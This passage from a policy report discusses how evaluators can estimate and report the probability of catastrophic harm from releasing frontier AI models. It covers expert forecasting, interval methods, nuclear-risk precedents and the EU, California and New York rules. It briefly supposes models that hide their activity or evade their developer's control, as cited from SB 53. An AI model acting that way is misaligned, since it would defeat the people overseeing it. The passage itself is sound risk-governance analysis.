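Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, which AI agents had found and a computer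 had checked.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Some also predicted faster progress in AI's abilities than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to about 75%.

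This record should worry anyone who plans safeguards around a date that experts suggest. It matters less to an evaluator assessing a finished model, because she can test what the model does now. She needs other people's judgement mainly for the later steps, such as how many attackers there are and how often they fail, and forecasters have no comparable record on those.

It is also hard to choose experts by reputation. Superforecasters were the most accurate group in forecasting the laboratory trial but among the least accurate in forecasting AI progress.

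### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that chooses experts by testing them. Besides the questions the organisers want answered, the experts answer test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

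The method scores two things. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Over 20 test questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. If six answers fall outside the range, three below and three above, and the rest divide evenly around the middle estimates, the score is about 0.1. If twelve fall outside, split the same way, it is about one in a million.

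The other score measures informativeness, which is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores can vary by factors of thousands and informativeness scores vary much less, so an overconfident expert can't make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges.

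Rougier and Crucifix feared that a risk manager would prefer an overconfident expert to an honest one. Cooke's test can expose overconfidence in an afternoon, before any flood happens. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100, one of the uncertainties that a planner on the Thames most needs assessed.

There is reasonable evidence that the weighting helps. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared it with equal weights in 33 professional studies. It did better in 32 of them on the questions that had set the weights, but that comparison favours the method. When they used some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to check the result, it still did better in 26. Most of the gain came from much more informative ranges,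 though calibration was somewhat worse. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in an earlier check on fewer studies, and Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, but 26 out of 33 is unlikely to be luck.

AI evaluators could try this with little effort by asking experts how often a particular model will complete a simulated network attack, what an uplift trial will find, or how many ransomware attacks police will record next quarter. Comparing experts' answers with the results might have shown which of SaferAI's two groups was better at interpreting Cybench scores. SaferAI's larger study gave every expert the same weight, so someone with a poor forecasting record would have counted as much as someone with a good one.

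Nobody can write test questions about AI-enabled catastrophes that have never happened, so the best available evidence on how much weighting forecasters would help comes from the 15 who did well on the laboratory trial. Relying on them alone would have lowered the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers would still have spanned a 70-fold range.

### The reactor study of 1975

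Nuclear engineers once faced a similar problem. American regulators had argued that even the worst accident would be harmless, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In the 1960s experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through these barriers. The regulators then had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, and for that they needed its probability.

In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, estimated the probability of a nuclear reactor meltdown. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown. They estimated the probability of each failure from operating records where these existed and otherwise from judgement. They concluded that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation.

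The breakdown of that figure was more useful than the figure itself. Safety rules had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor fault in its water supply. A valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

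By then the study's reputation had suffered. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites, and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error ranges were "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, weak statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

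A common cause of failure can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in a million times. But if a fire disables both once in 10,000 times, the true risk is about a hundred times higher. The same can happen in a chain of AI risks. For example, a new model that is unusually good at hiding its activity might make every step of a cyberattack easier at once.

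American power reactors had run for roughly 400 to 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied a 2 to 2.5% chance that one would have happened by then. That is low enough to raise doubts about the estimate, but a single accident can't prove it wrong or show how far off it was.

Regulators used the method more after the accident, because it had drawn attention to the kind of failure that occurred, and because engineers who disagreed with a number could find the assumption behind it and correct it. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years.

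SaferAI hopes that AI risk models will improve in the same way. This will be harder, because engineers could study the same reactor designs for decades and count how often pumps and valves failed, whereas attackers adapt and AI developers replace their models within months. But if forecasters make predictions about the individual links, rapid change will also give them more chances to learn from their mistakes.

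### Whose guess the experts have to beat

No study has tested the fourth premise directly by comparing elicited probabilities of harm with the guesses of the people who decide on releases. The nearest evidence is mixed. Todd found that company leaders had predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than AI experts or superforecasters. Those leaders make the decisions for most releases, so they might have done better to rely on their own forecasts on that subject.

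They know their own unreleased models, which explains some of that success, but this doesn't make them experts on criminal gangs or virus laboratories. They also have a financial reason to think a release is safe. An evaluator who consults specialists on those subjects, and first tests them on questions with known answers, is likely to know more than a chief executive working alone.

The final probability has not been shown to be more accurate as well, and reasonable forecasters can differ by a factor of 200, which is enough to change most release decisions. Some critics conclude that such numbers should not guide public policy at all. But a leader who rejects them still has to decide, and when experts have estimated each step in the chain, colleagues can at least find the step they disagree about and ask for a trial that would test it.

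## Proposals to report uncertainty without a single probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say nobody can justify these estimates to a sceptic, though they don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. If it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it should give them a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

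### Three ways to justify a forecast

The first way to estimate a probability is inductive, from records of similar events. An insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Good comparisons are harder to find for a political event such as a country leaving the euro. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are none for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

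A deductive forecast relies on a trusted theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of impacts larger than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves subjective forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12% or less. The reasons participants wrote down were mostly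 speculation that anyone might offer.

A good track record could justify a number that the forecaster can't explain, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know the exact probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F and G forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers.

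That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because F and G answer different questions and disagree about only one event in a hundred. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough. But the break-even probability in the invented release decision was 0.01%. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 0.01% would take about 100,000 questions, all about events rarer than one in 10,000, and no AI evaluator will ever have such a record.

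### From extinction to one model in one year

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and allow that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". An evaluator could therefore still give a probability to the chief executive who decides on a release. But this exception suits a company risking its own money better than one releasing a dangerous model. The people whom an attack using the model would hurt have no say in the release, and the company surely owes them a justification if a government owes one to the people it restricts.

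The argument is also weaker for narrower claims. Suppose the question is whether a particular model will help criminals cause $1 billion in ransomware damage within a year of its release. Police and insurers have records of earlier attacks. Evaluators can test some of the steps, and forecasters can build a track record by predicting the test results. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects.

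A pandemic engineered with a model's help is much closer to the proposals' original case, because it has no past examples and forecasters disagree widely about how likely it is.

Even someone who distrusts all these numbers has to choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. A reader commented under their essay that the risk could also be high, so a policy should make sense in that case too. The reader is right, because treating the risk as zero is no easier to justify than an estimate of 10%.

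### A die with three hidden faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than one number in order to separate randomness from ignorance, which a single probability mixes together.

Suppose a six-sided die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three hidden faces. The "Belief" in a star, a technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6 because one face is known to have a star. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 17% and 67%.

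If you had to give one number, you could follow Lohn and say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. You could also treat each hidden face as a coin toss, which gives (1 + 3 × ½) ÷ 6 = 2.5/6, or about 42%. Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows that the true probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Someone who has seen all six faces and counted two stars would also say 1/3, but only you would pay to see more faces before betting. A company's leaders face the same choice when they decide whether to run another test before releasing a model.

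Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Plausibility is the first part plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first part by the sum of the first two.

In an earlier study of extinction risk, one group put the probability at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Nobody asked either group how much it didn't know, so Lohn shows what their members might have meant by these figures.

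| Possible meaning | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with full knowledge | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried, with little knowledge | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The people in the last two rows see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. A decision-maker who learned this would know which disagreements to look into.

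The second row also shows a weakness in Lohn's formula. Someone who admits to knowing almost nothing gets a probability of 25% from very little evidence. If the evidence for a catastrophe grew from 0.05% to 0.15%, the probability would rise to 50%. Few people who knew so little would bet at those odds.

### Combining two experts

Lohn also describes ways to combine experts' answers. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe, another is 20% confident, and both assign the remainder to ignorance. Neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their combined Belief rises to 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%.

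If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, the other assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety, multiplying their answers gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe (0.15 × 0.2), 68% for agreement on safety (0.85 × 0.8) and 29% for conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief in catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so both are 4.2%.

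Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. AI evaluators have often read the same studies, and for such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and would give about 17% here. The same two opening statements can therefore lead to a combined Belief from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this variety "an important shortcoming" and accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities because they have had less practice.

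The simplest part of the proposal avoids most of these problems. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For Claude Opus 4, an honest evaluator might have answered "some" to both questions and explained that most of the doubt came from not knowing how much a better written plan would help in a real attack.

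According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists may report a subjective probability together with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is, much as the IPCC adds a level of confidence. This judgement helps decision-makers choose whether to act now or gather more data.

### Intervals and the break-even point

An evaluator can also give an interval, from the lowest to the highest probability she thinks reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the appeal of intervals with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Anyone who gave an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste would be making it up.

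Exact figures can also lead to an interval. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance that an attacker gets past a model's filters and a 1% chance that the attacker escapes the company's monitoring. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker beats both is 0.01%. If the same trick defeats both, the chance is 1%, and if success against one always means failure against the other, it is zero. Without knowing how the safeguards are related, the evaluator can say only that the chance is between 0 and 1%.

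This problem grows quickly in longer chains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that five uncertain quantities form ten pairs, while ten form 45. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent.

The release decision at the start of this report had a break-even probability of 0.01%, because the model was worth $100 million and the harm would cost $1 trillion. Three hypothetical intervals show when a single number would help.

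| Evaluator's interval | Expected loss at the lower end | Expected loss at the upper end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 0.005% | $1 million | $50 million | Release |
| 0.001% to 0.5% | $10 million | $5 billion | Not settled |
| 0.05% to 2% | $500 million | $20 billion | Do not release |

In the first and last rows, the whole interval lies on one side of the break-even point. Smith and Stern's question about a limit therefore has a clear answer, and the evaluator doesn't need a best guess. In the middle row, the interval includes the break-even point, so the leaders need another rule to decide.

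Lohn's ranges would almost never settle whether a company should release a model. The Plausibility of a harm falls below 0.01% only if the evidence makes the evaluator more than 99.99% certain that the harm won't happen. Capability tests can't supply such evidence, so a company that required it would never release anything. If the company looked only at Belief, it would release almost everything, because there is little direct evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened.

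Comparisons between safeguards depend less on the choice of risk model. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different figures for the damage and still rank the same safeguard as preventing more of it, though that ranking can't show whether the system with the better safeguard is safe enough to release.

### Guarding against the worst case

When a probability interval extends to both sides of the decision threshold, one rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, tests this rule on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The table gives the average payoffs of four of the six options at three of those probabilities.

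| Option | Heads 28% | Heads 40% | Heads 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for heads, nothing for tails | 1.12 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 4 for tails, nothing for heads | 2.88 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 for heads, 2 for tails | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 2.35 either way | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Someone who follows the worst-case rule takes the fixed payment of 2.35, because each of the other options can average less. But at every probability in the range, at least one other option is better than the fixed payment. The third option is better whenever the chance of heads is above 35%, which covers most of the range. Following the rule means giving up that likely gain to avoid a shortfall of at most 0.07.

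In AI, the costs of holding back and of releasing are both much larger. Suppose that ten models each get an interval from 0.001% to 0.5%. The worst-case rule holds back all ten, and the company loses $1 billion in benefits. If a better-informed evaluator would have put each probability at 0.002%, the expected loss from releasing them all would have been $200 million, less than the benefits lost. If she would have put it at 0.3%, the expected loss would have been $30 billion, and holding them back would have been the better choice.

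The rule also makes the decision depend on the upper end of the interval, which is the hardest end to estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen, so the models' results may be closer to a lower bound. An evaluator who is less sure will give a wider interval, and the rule then holds back an AI model simply because nobody has studied it. That may be right when further tests are easy to run, but it is harder to accept when no test could narrow the interval much.

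Decisions that come one after another cause a further problem. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, and someone offers you a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads. Then they offer you a second bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If you apply the worst-case rule to each bet separately, you refuse both, but accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Considering the bets together solves this example, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one rule philosophers have proposed for such cases has odd results elsewhere.

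Other rules are less pessimistic but often leave the decision-maker to choose among several options. One keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the interval. In Troffaes's example, it rules out the fixed payment but keeps the other three options in the table. In the middle row of the release table, it would allow either releasing the model or holding it back.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to choose a decision method for such releases as an unsolved problem. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities in a thesis that applies them to climate policy, but calls its conclusions "largely negative" because deciding under severe uncertainty is difficult whatever the method.

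### An interval needs an owner too

Rougier and Crucifix could reply that an interval is also somebody's judgement. This is easy to miss in Lohn's example because everyone knows that a die has six faces, so anyone who has seen the same three has to accept 1/6 and 4/6 as the limits. But the number of ways an AI model could cause a disaster is unknown. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't even imagine all the relevant events, so they can't list the possibilities that would need probabilities. An upper limit of 0.5% therefore rests on an evaluator's opinion of what she may have missed, just as a single probability would, and someone has to defend that limit and change it when the evidence changes.

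The limits of an interval can also be falsely precise. If 0.02% is too exact, a reader can fairly ask why the interval ends at 0.5% instead of 0.4% or 0.7%. One could give a range for each end, and then a range for the ends of those ranges, with no natural stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends using the simplest description that is good enough for the purpose. For example, a calculation for aiming a cannon can ignore the moon's gravity, but a prediction of the tides has to include it.

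Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, cited by Rougier and Crucifix, defend single probabilities with a similar idea. In their view, exact probabilities belong to "simplifying models" of reasoning, which are worth using because they explain and inform more than complicated alternatives do. Formal logic is likewise useful to people who know its limits, even though it represents the ordinary word "if" poorly. A single probability is easy to combine with other figures and to compare with a break-even point.

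Single probabilities also make it easier to reward accurate evaluators. Some scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score only if they state the probability they really hold. Mathematicians have proved that no rule giving a single numerical score can do the same for intervals of probability. Cooke's method scores ranges, but for quantities that someone can later measure, such as the number of attacks in a year. Knowing whether a harm happened isn't enough to tell whether its probability was between 0.001% and 0.5%.

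The second premise makes two claims. The first, that total uncertainty has to be someone's judgement, still holds when uncertainty is reported as an interval or as Belief and Plausibility. The second, that this judgement must be a single probability, is false, because an evaluator can instead state an interval that covers everything she is unsure about. Sometimes that interval is enough to settle the decision. When it isn't, a single probability or a worst-case rule can settle it.

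An evaluator can also report both a single probability and a range. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) combines exact and imprecise probabilities in one model and treats them as two aspects of the same opinion. For example, she could tell a company's leaders that her best guess is 0.02%, but that anything from 0.001% to 0.5% seems reasonable to her. Leaders who go by expected value would use 0.02%, and leaders who guard against the worst case would use 0.5%. Both groups would hold back the AI model here, but if her best guess were 0.005%, only the second group would.

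## What laws, codes and reporting standards ask developers to state

An evaluator could give a company's leaders both a best guess and a range for the probability of harm, but might never do so unless required to. Of the European, Californian and New York rules for the most advanced AI models, only the European rules call for an estimate of this probability, and they let the developer give it in words rather than numbers.

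### A probability that can be a word

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter promise to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk they identify. They must do this before they put a model on the market, but they can choose the format. The Code's examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, a single word such as "moderate", and the entry "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says this step "quantifies" probability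 and severity, which overstates the requirement, because a company can comply without giving any number.

The choice of format matters a lot to decision-makers, because they can calculate an expected loss from numbers but not from ratings such as "unlikely" and "high". Suppose a company estimates a yearly chance of 0.01% to 0.1% that its model will cause damage of €1 billion to €10 billion. The expected loss is then between €100,000 and €10 million a year, which decision-makers can compare with the model's benefits.

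The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add protections, and then assess it again. To make this decision, it defines risk tiers by what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds that developers already use. The company must take its probability estimate into account, but it doesn't have to build risk estimates into the tiers, so the limit it finally applies can depend on capability alone.

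The Code sets no maximum risk, but requires each company to write its own criteria and explain why they keep the risk acceptable. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong. For example, tests may have missed some of what the model can do, or someone may switch off a safeguard, as happened with Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms. This resembles Rougier and Crucifix's demand for total uncertainty, but a company can widen its margin without telling anyone how probable it thinks the harm is.

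### Who receives the estimate and who answers for it

The estimate goes to the European AI Office, which assesses whether companies comply. The Office normally receives a report on each model by the day of release, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report contains the company's reasoning and assumptions, all the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

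The Code also requires the company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Rougier and Crucifix complained about experts who reveal such conditions only after a forecast has failed. A company that said its case depended on working filters, for example, would have to update its report if the filters stopped working.

The public sees much less, because companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. An official in Brussels might read that a company puts a risk at 1%, while the public reads only a general description.

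The Code describes how companies can assign responsibility for risk. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks from their own work. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and takes charge of risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or products, so the person responsible for the estimate has less to gain from a launch. An internal auditor checks that the system works.

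That helps with the third premise, that the decision-maker needs a judgement someone answers for. But the Code makes people responsible for managing risk without requiring any of them to adopt the probability as their own opinion, so the AI Office could receive a compromise figure that nobody at the company believes.

The fifth premise is that the decision-maker chooses and checks the expert in a way that rewards accuracy. The AI Office doesn't choose the company's evaluators, though the company must explain how it chose any outside ones. Two of the Code's requirements offer a starting point for checking accuracy. The safety margin has to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose past assessments proved too optimistic should leave a wider margin. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models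 has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions.

Those forecasts will prove right or wrong fairly soon. If the AI Office scored them, it would learn whose forecasts of AI progress to trust, but less about whose judgement to trust on biological attacks.

### California and New York

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines the harm more exactly than Anthropic's ratings do. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A risk of such an incident counts as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material",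 but the law doesn't specify how probable the incident must be to meet that standard.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review both before a release. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't prescribe a form for those results, so a developer could give test scores, a verbal rating or a probability. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months.

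*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law trusts AI companies to design their own practices and disclose their evidence because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Officials can check definite claims more easily, so this approach would work better if companies gave numbers instead of words like "low".

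New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law.

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went further by barring developers from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Somebody would have had to decide how likely a catastrophe could be before the risk became unreasonable. The amendment dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The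 new state office that will run the scheme can consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for probabilities later.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the probability of harm | Required, in numbers or words | Not required | Not required |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Each company sets and justifies its own | None in the law | None in the law |
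| Named person who answers for the assessment | No, but companies assign responsibilities | No | No, only contacts for official inquiries |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

In both states, the company as a whole is responsible for what it publishes, and only the attorney general can seek fines. New York requires each large developer to have three contacts who receive questions from officials, but these contacts may have had no part in making the risk ratings they are asked about.

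California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This provision doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### A standard for reporting the tests

A law that requires developers to summarise their results does not settle what a good summary contains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes worked examples of good reporting and a three-page template. The standard should help companies present their results clearly and help outsiders tell whether a report has enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were.

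Under the proposal, the public needs to know what the tests cover, how evaluators run them, and how the results inform decisions. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4, for example, did not show readers how much weight the uplift trial carried against the other tests, or what result would have led to the opposite decision.

Better reporting of this kind would make an evaluator's probability of harm easier to check. It can't replace that probability, because even a perfectly described benchmark doesn't account for attackers or safeguards.

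### How much risk developers say they will accept

Neither the European code nor the American laws set a maximum risk, so the place to look for one is the developers' own frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

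The "best practice" column below shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Its overall score would be 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row includes risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. SaferAI thinks a framework should express it as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The graders would have given credit for a measurable condition stated in words, so the low scores do not simply reflect a preference for numbers.

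SaferAI marked companies against an approach its own researchers had helped develop, and the marking required judgement. The marks also measure what companies had written down rather than what they do, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. The overall percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding on tolerance, which readers can check by looking for a stated limit in each framework.

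The study also found little about who is accountable for decisions. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final say on major decisions such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance. A company that chooses some safeguards and rejects others has accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't easily examine that level if the company never states it. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its standards. When Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological weapons in August 2026, readers could see that the wording had changed. If the company had also published the highest probability of an attack it would accept, they could have asked whether it was now accepting more risk.

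In Britain, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety and recommends action on each. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Britain's AI Security Institute can test models, but it is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute's assessment differs from a company's.

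The proposal would suit those who, like Jeffrey, want scientists to supply probabilities and leave the value judgments to others. It would also make verbal ratings harder to defend, because ministers couldn't tell whether a "low" risk was within a numerical limit.

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), propose a way to use such a limit without basing every release on a new probability. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but it is harder to tell reliably whether a model exceeds it.

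They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the risk thresholds, and that risk estimates should inform decisions more directly if they become more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator will accept at most a 0.01% chance that a model brings about a particular catastrophe. Experts put the chance of a serious attempt at 20%, and the chance that the attackers then get past the safeguards at 10%, so the chance of both is 2%. To stay within the limit, the model's help must turn failure into success in no more than 0.5% of such cases (2% × 0.5% = 0.01%). The experts then estimate what result in an uplift trial would correspond to that 0.5%, and the company sets its capability threshold somewhat below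 that result. Evaluators then only have to run the trial for each new model.

This has two advantages over estimating the risk from scratch before each launch. The experts make the hardest judgements before any particular product depends on the answer, and everyone can see where the threshold came from.

But the threshold depends on estimates that can go out of date. If attackers learn to beat the safeguards half the time, the acceptable figure for the last step falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, even though the model has not changed. Somebody has to notice this and lower the threshold. With this scheme, evaluators need to give a probability of harm less often, but someone must still keep the estimate current and be able to defend it.

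### What a company risks by writing down a number

Suppose a company's evaluator writes that releasing a model carries a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion attack, the company releases it, and the attack happens. The victims' lawyers can tell a jury that the company knew the figure and went ahead. The decision may have been reasonable, since the expected loss was only $5 million, but that is hard to argue to jurors who have just heard from the victims. The lawyers would have had less to quote if the evaluator had written "low" instead of a number.

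The economist Kip Viscusi found evidence of such a reaction in experiments with mock jurors, described in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). The jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that expects this has a reason to discourage its evaluators from calculating anything.

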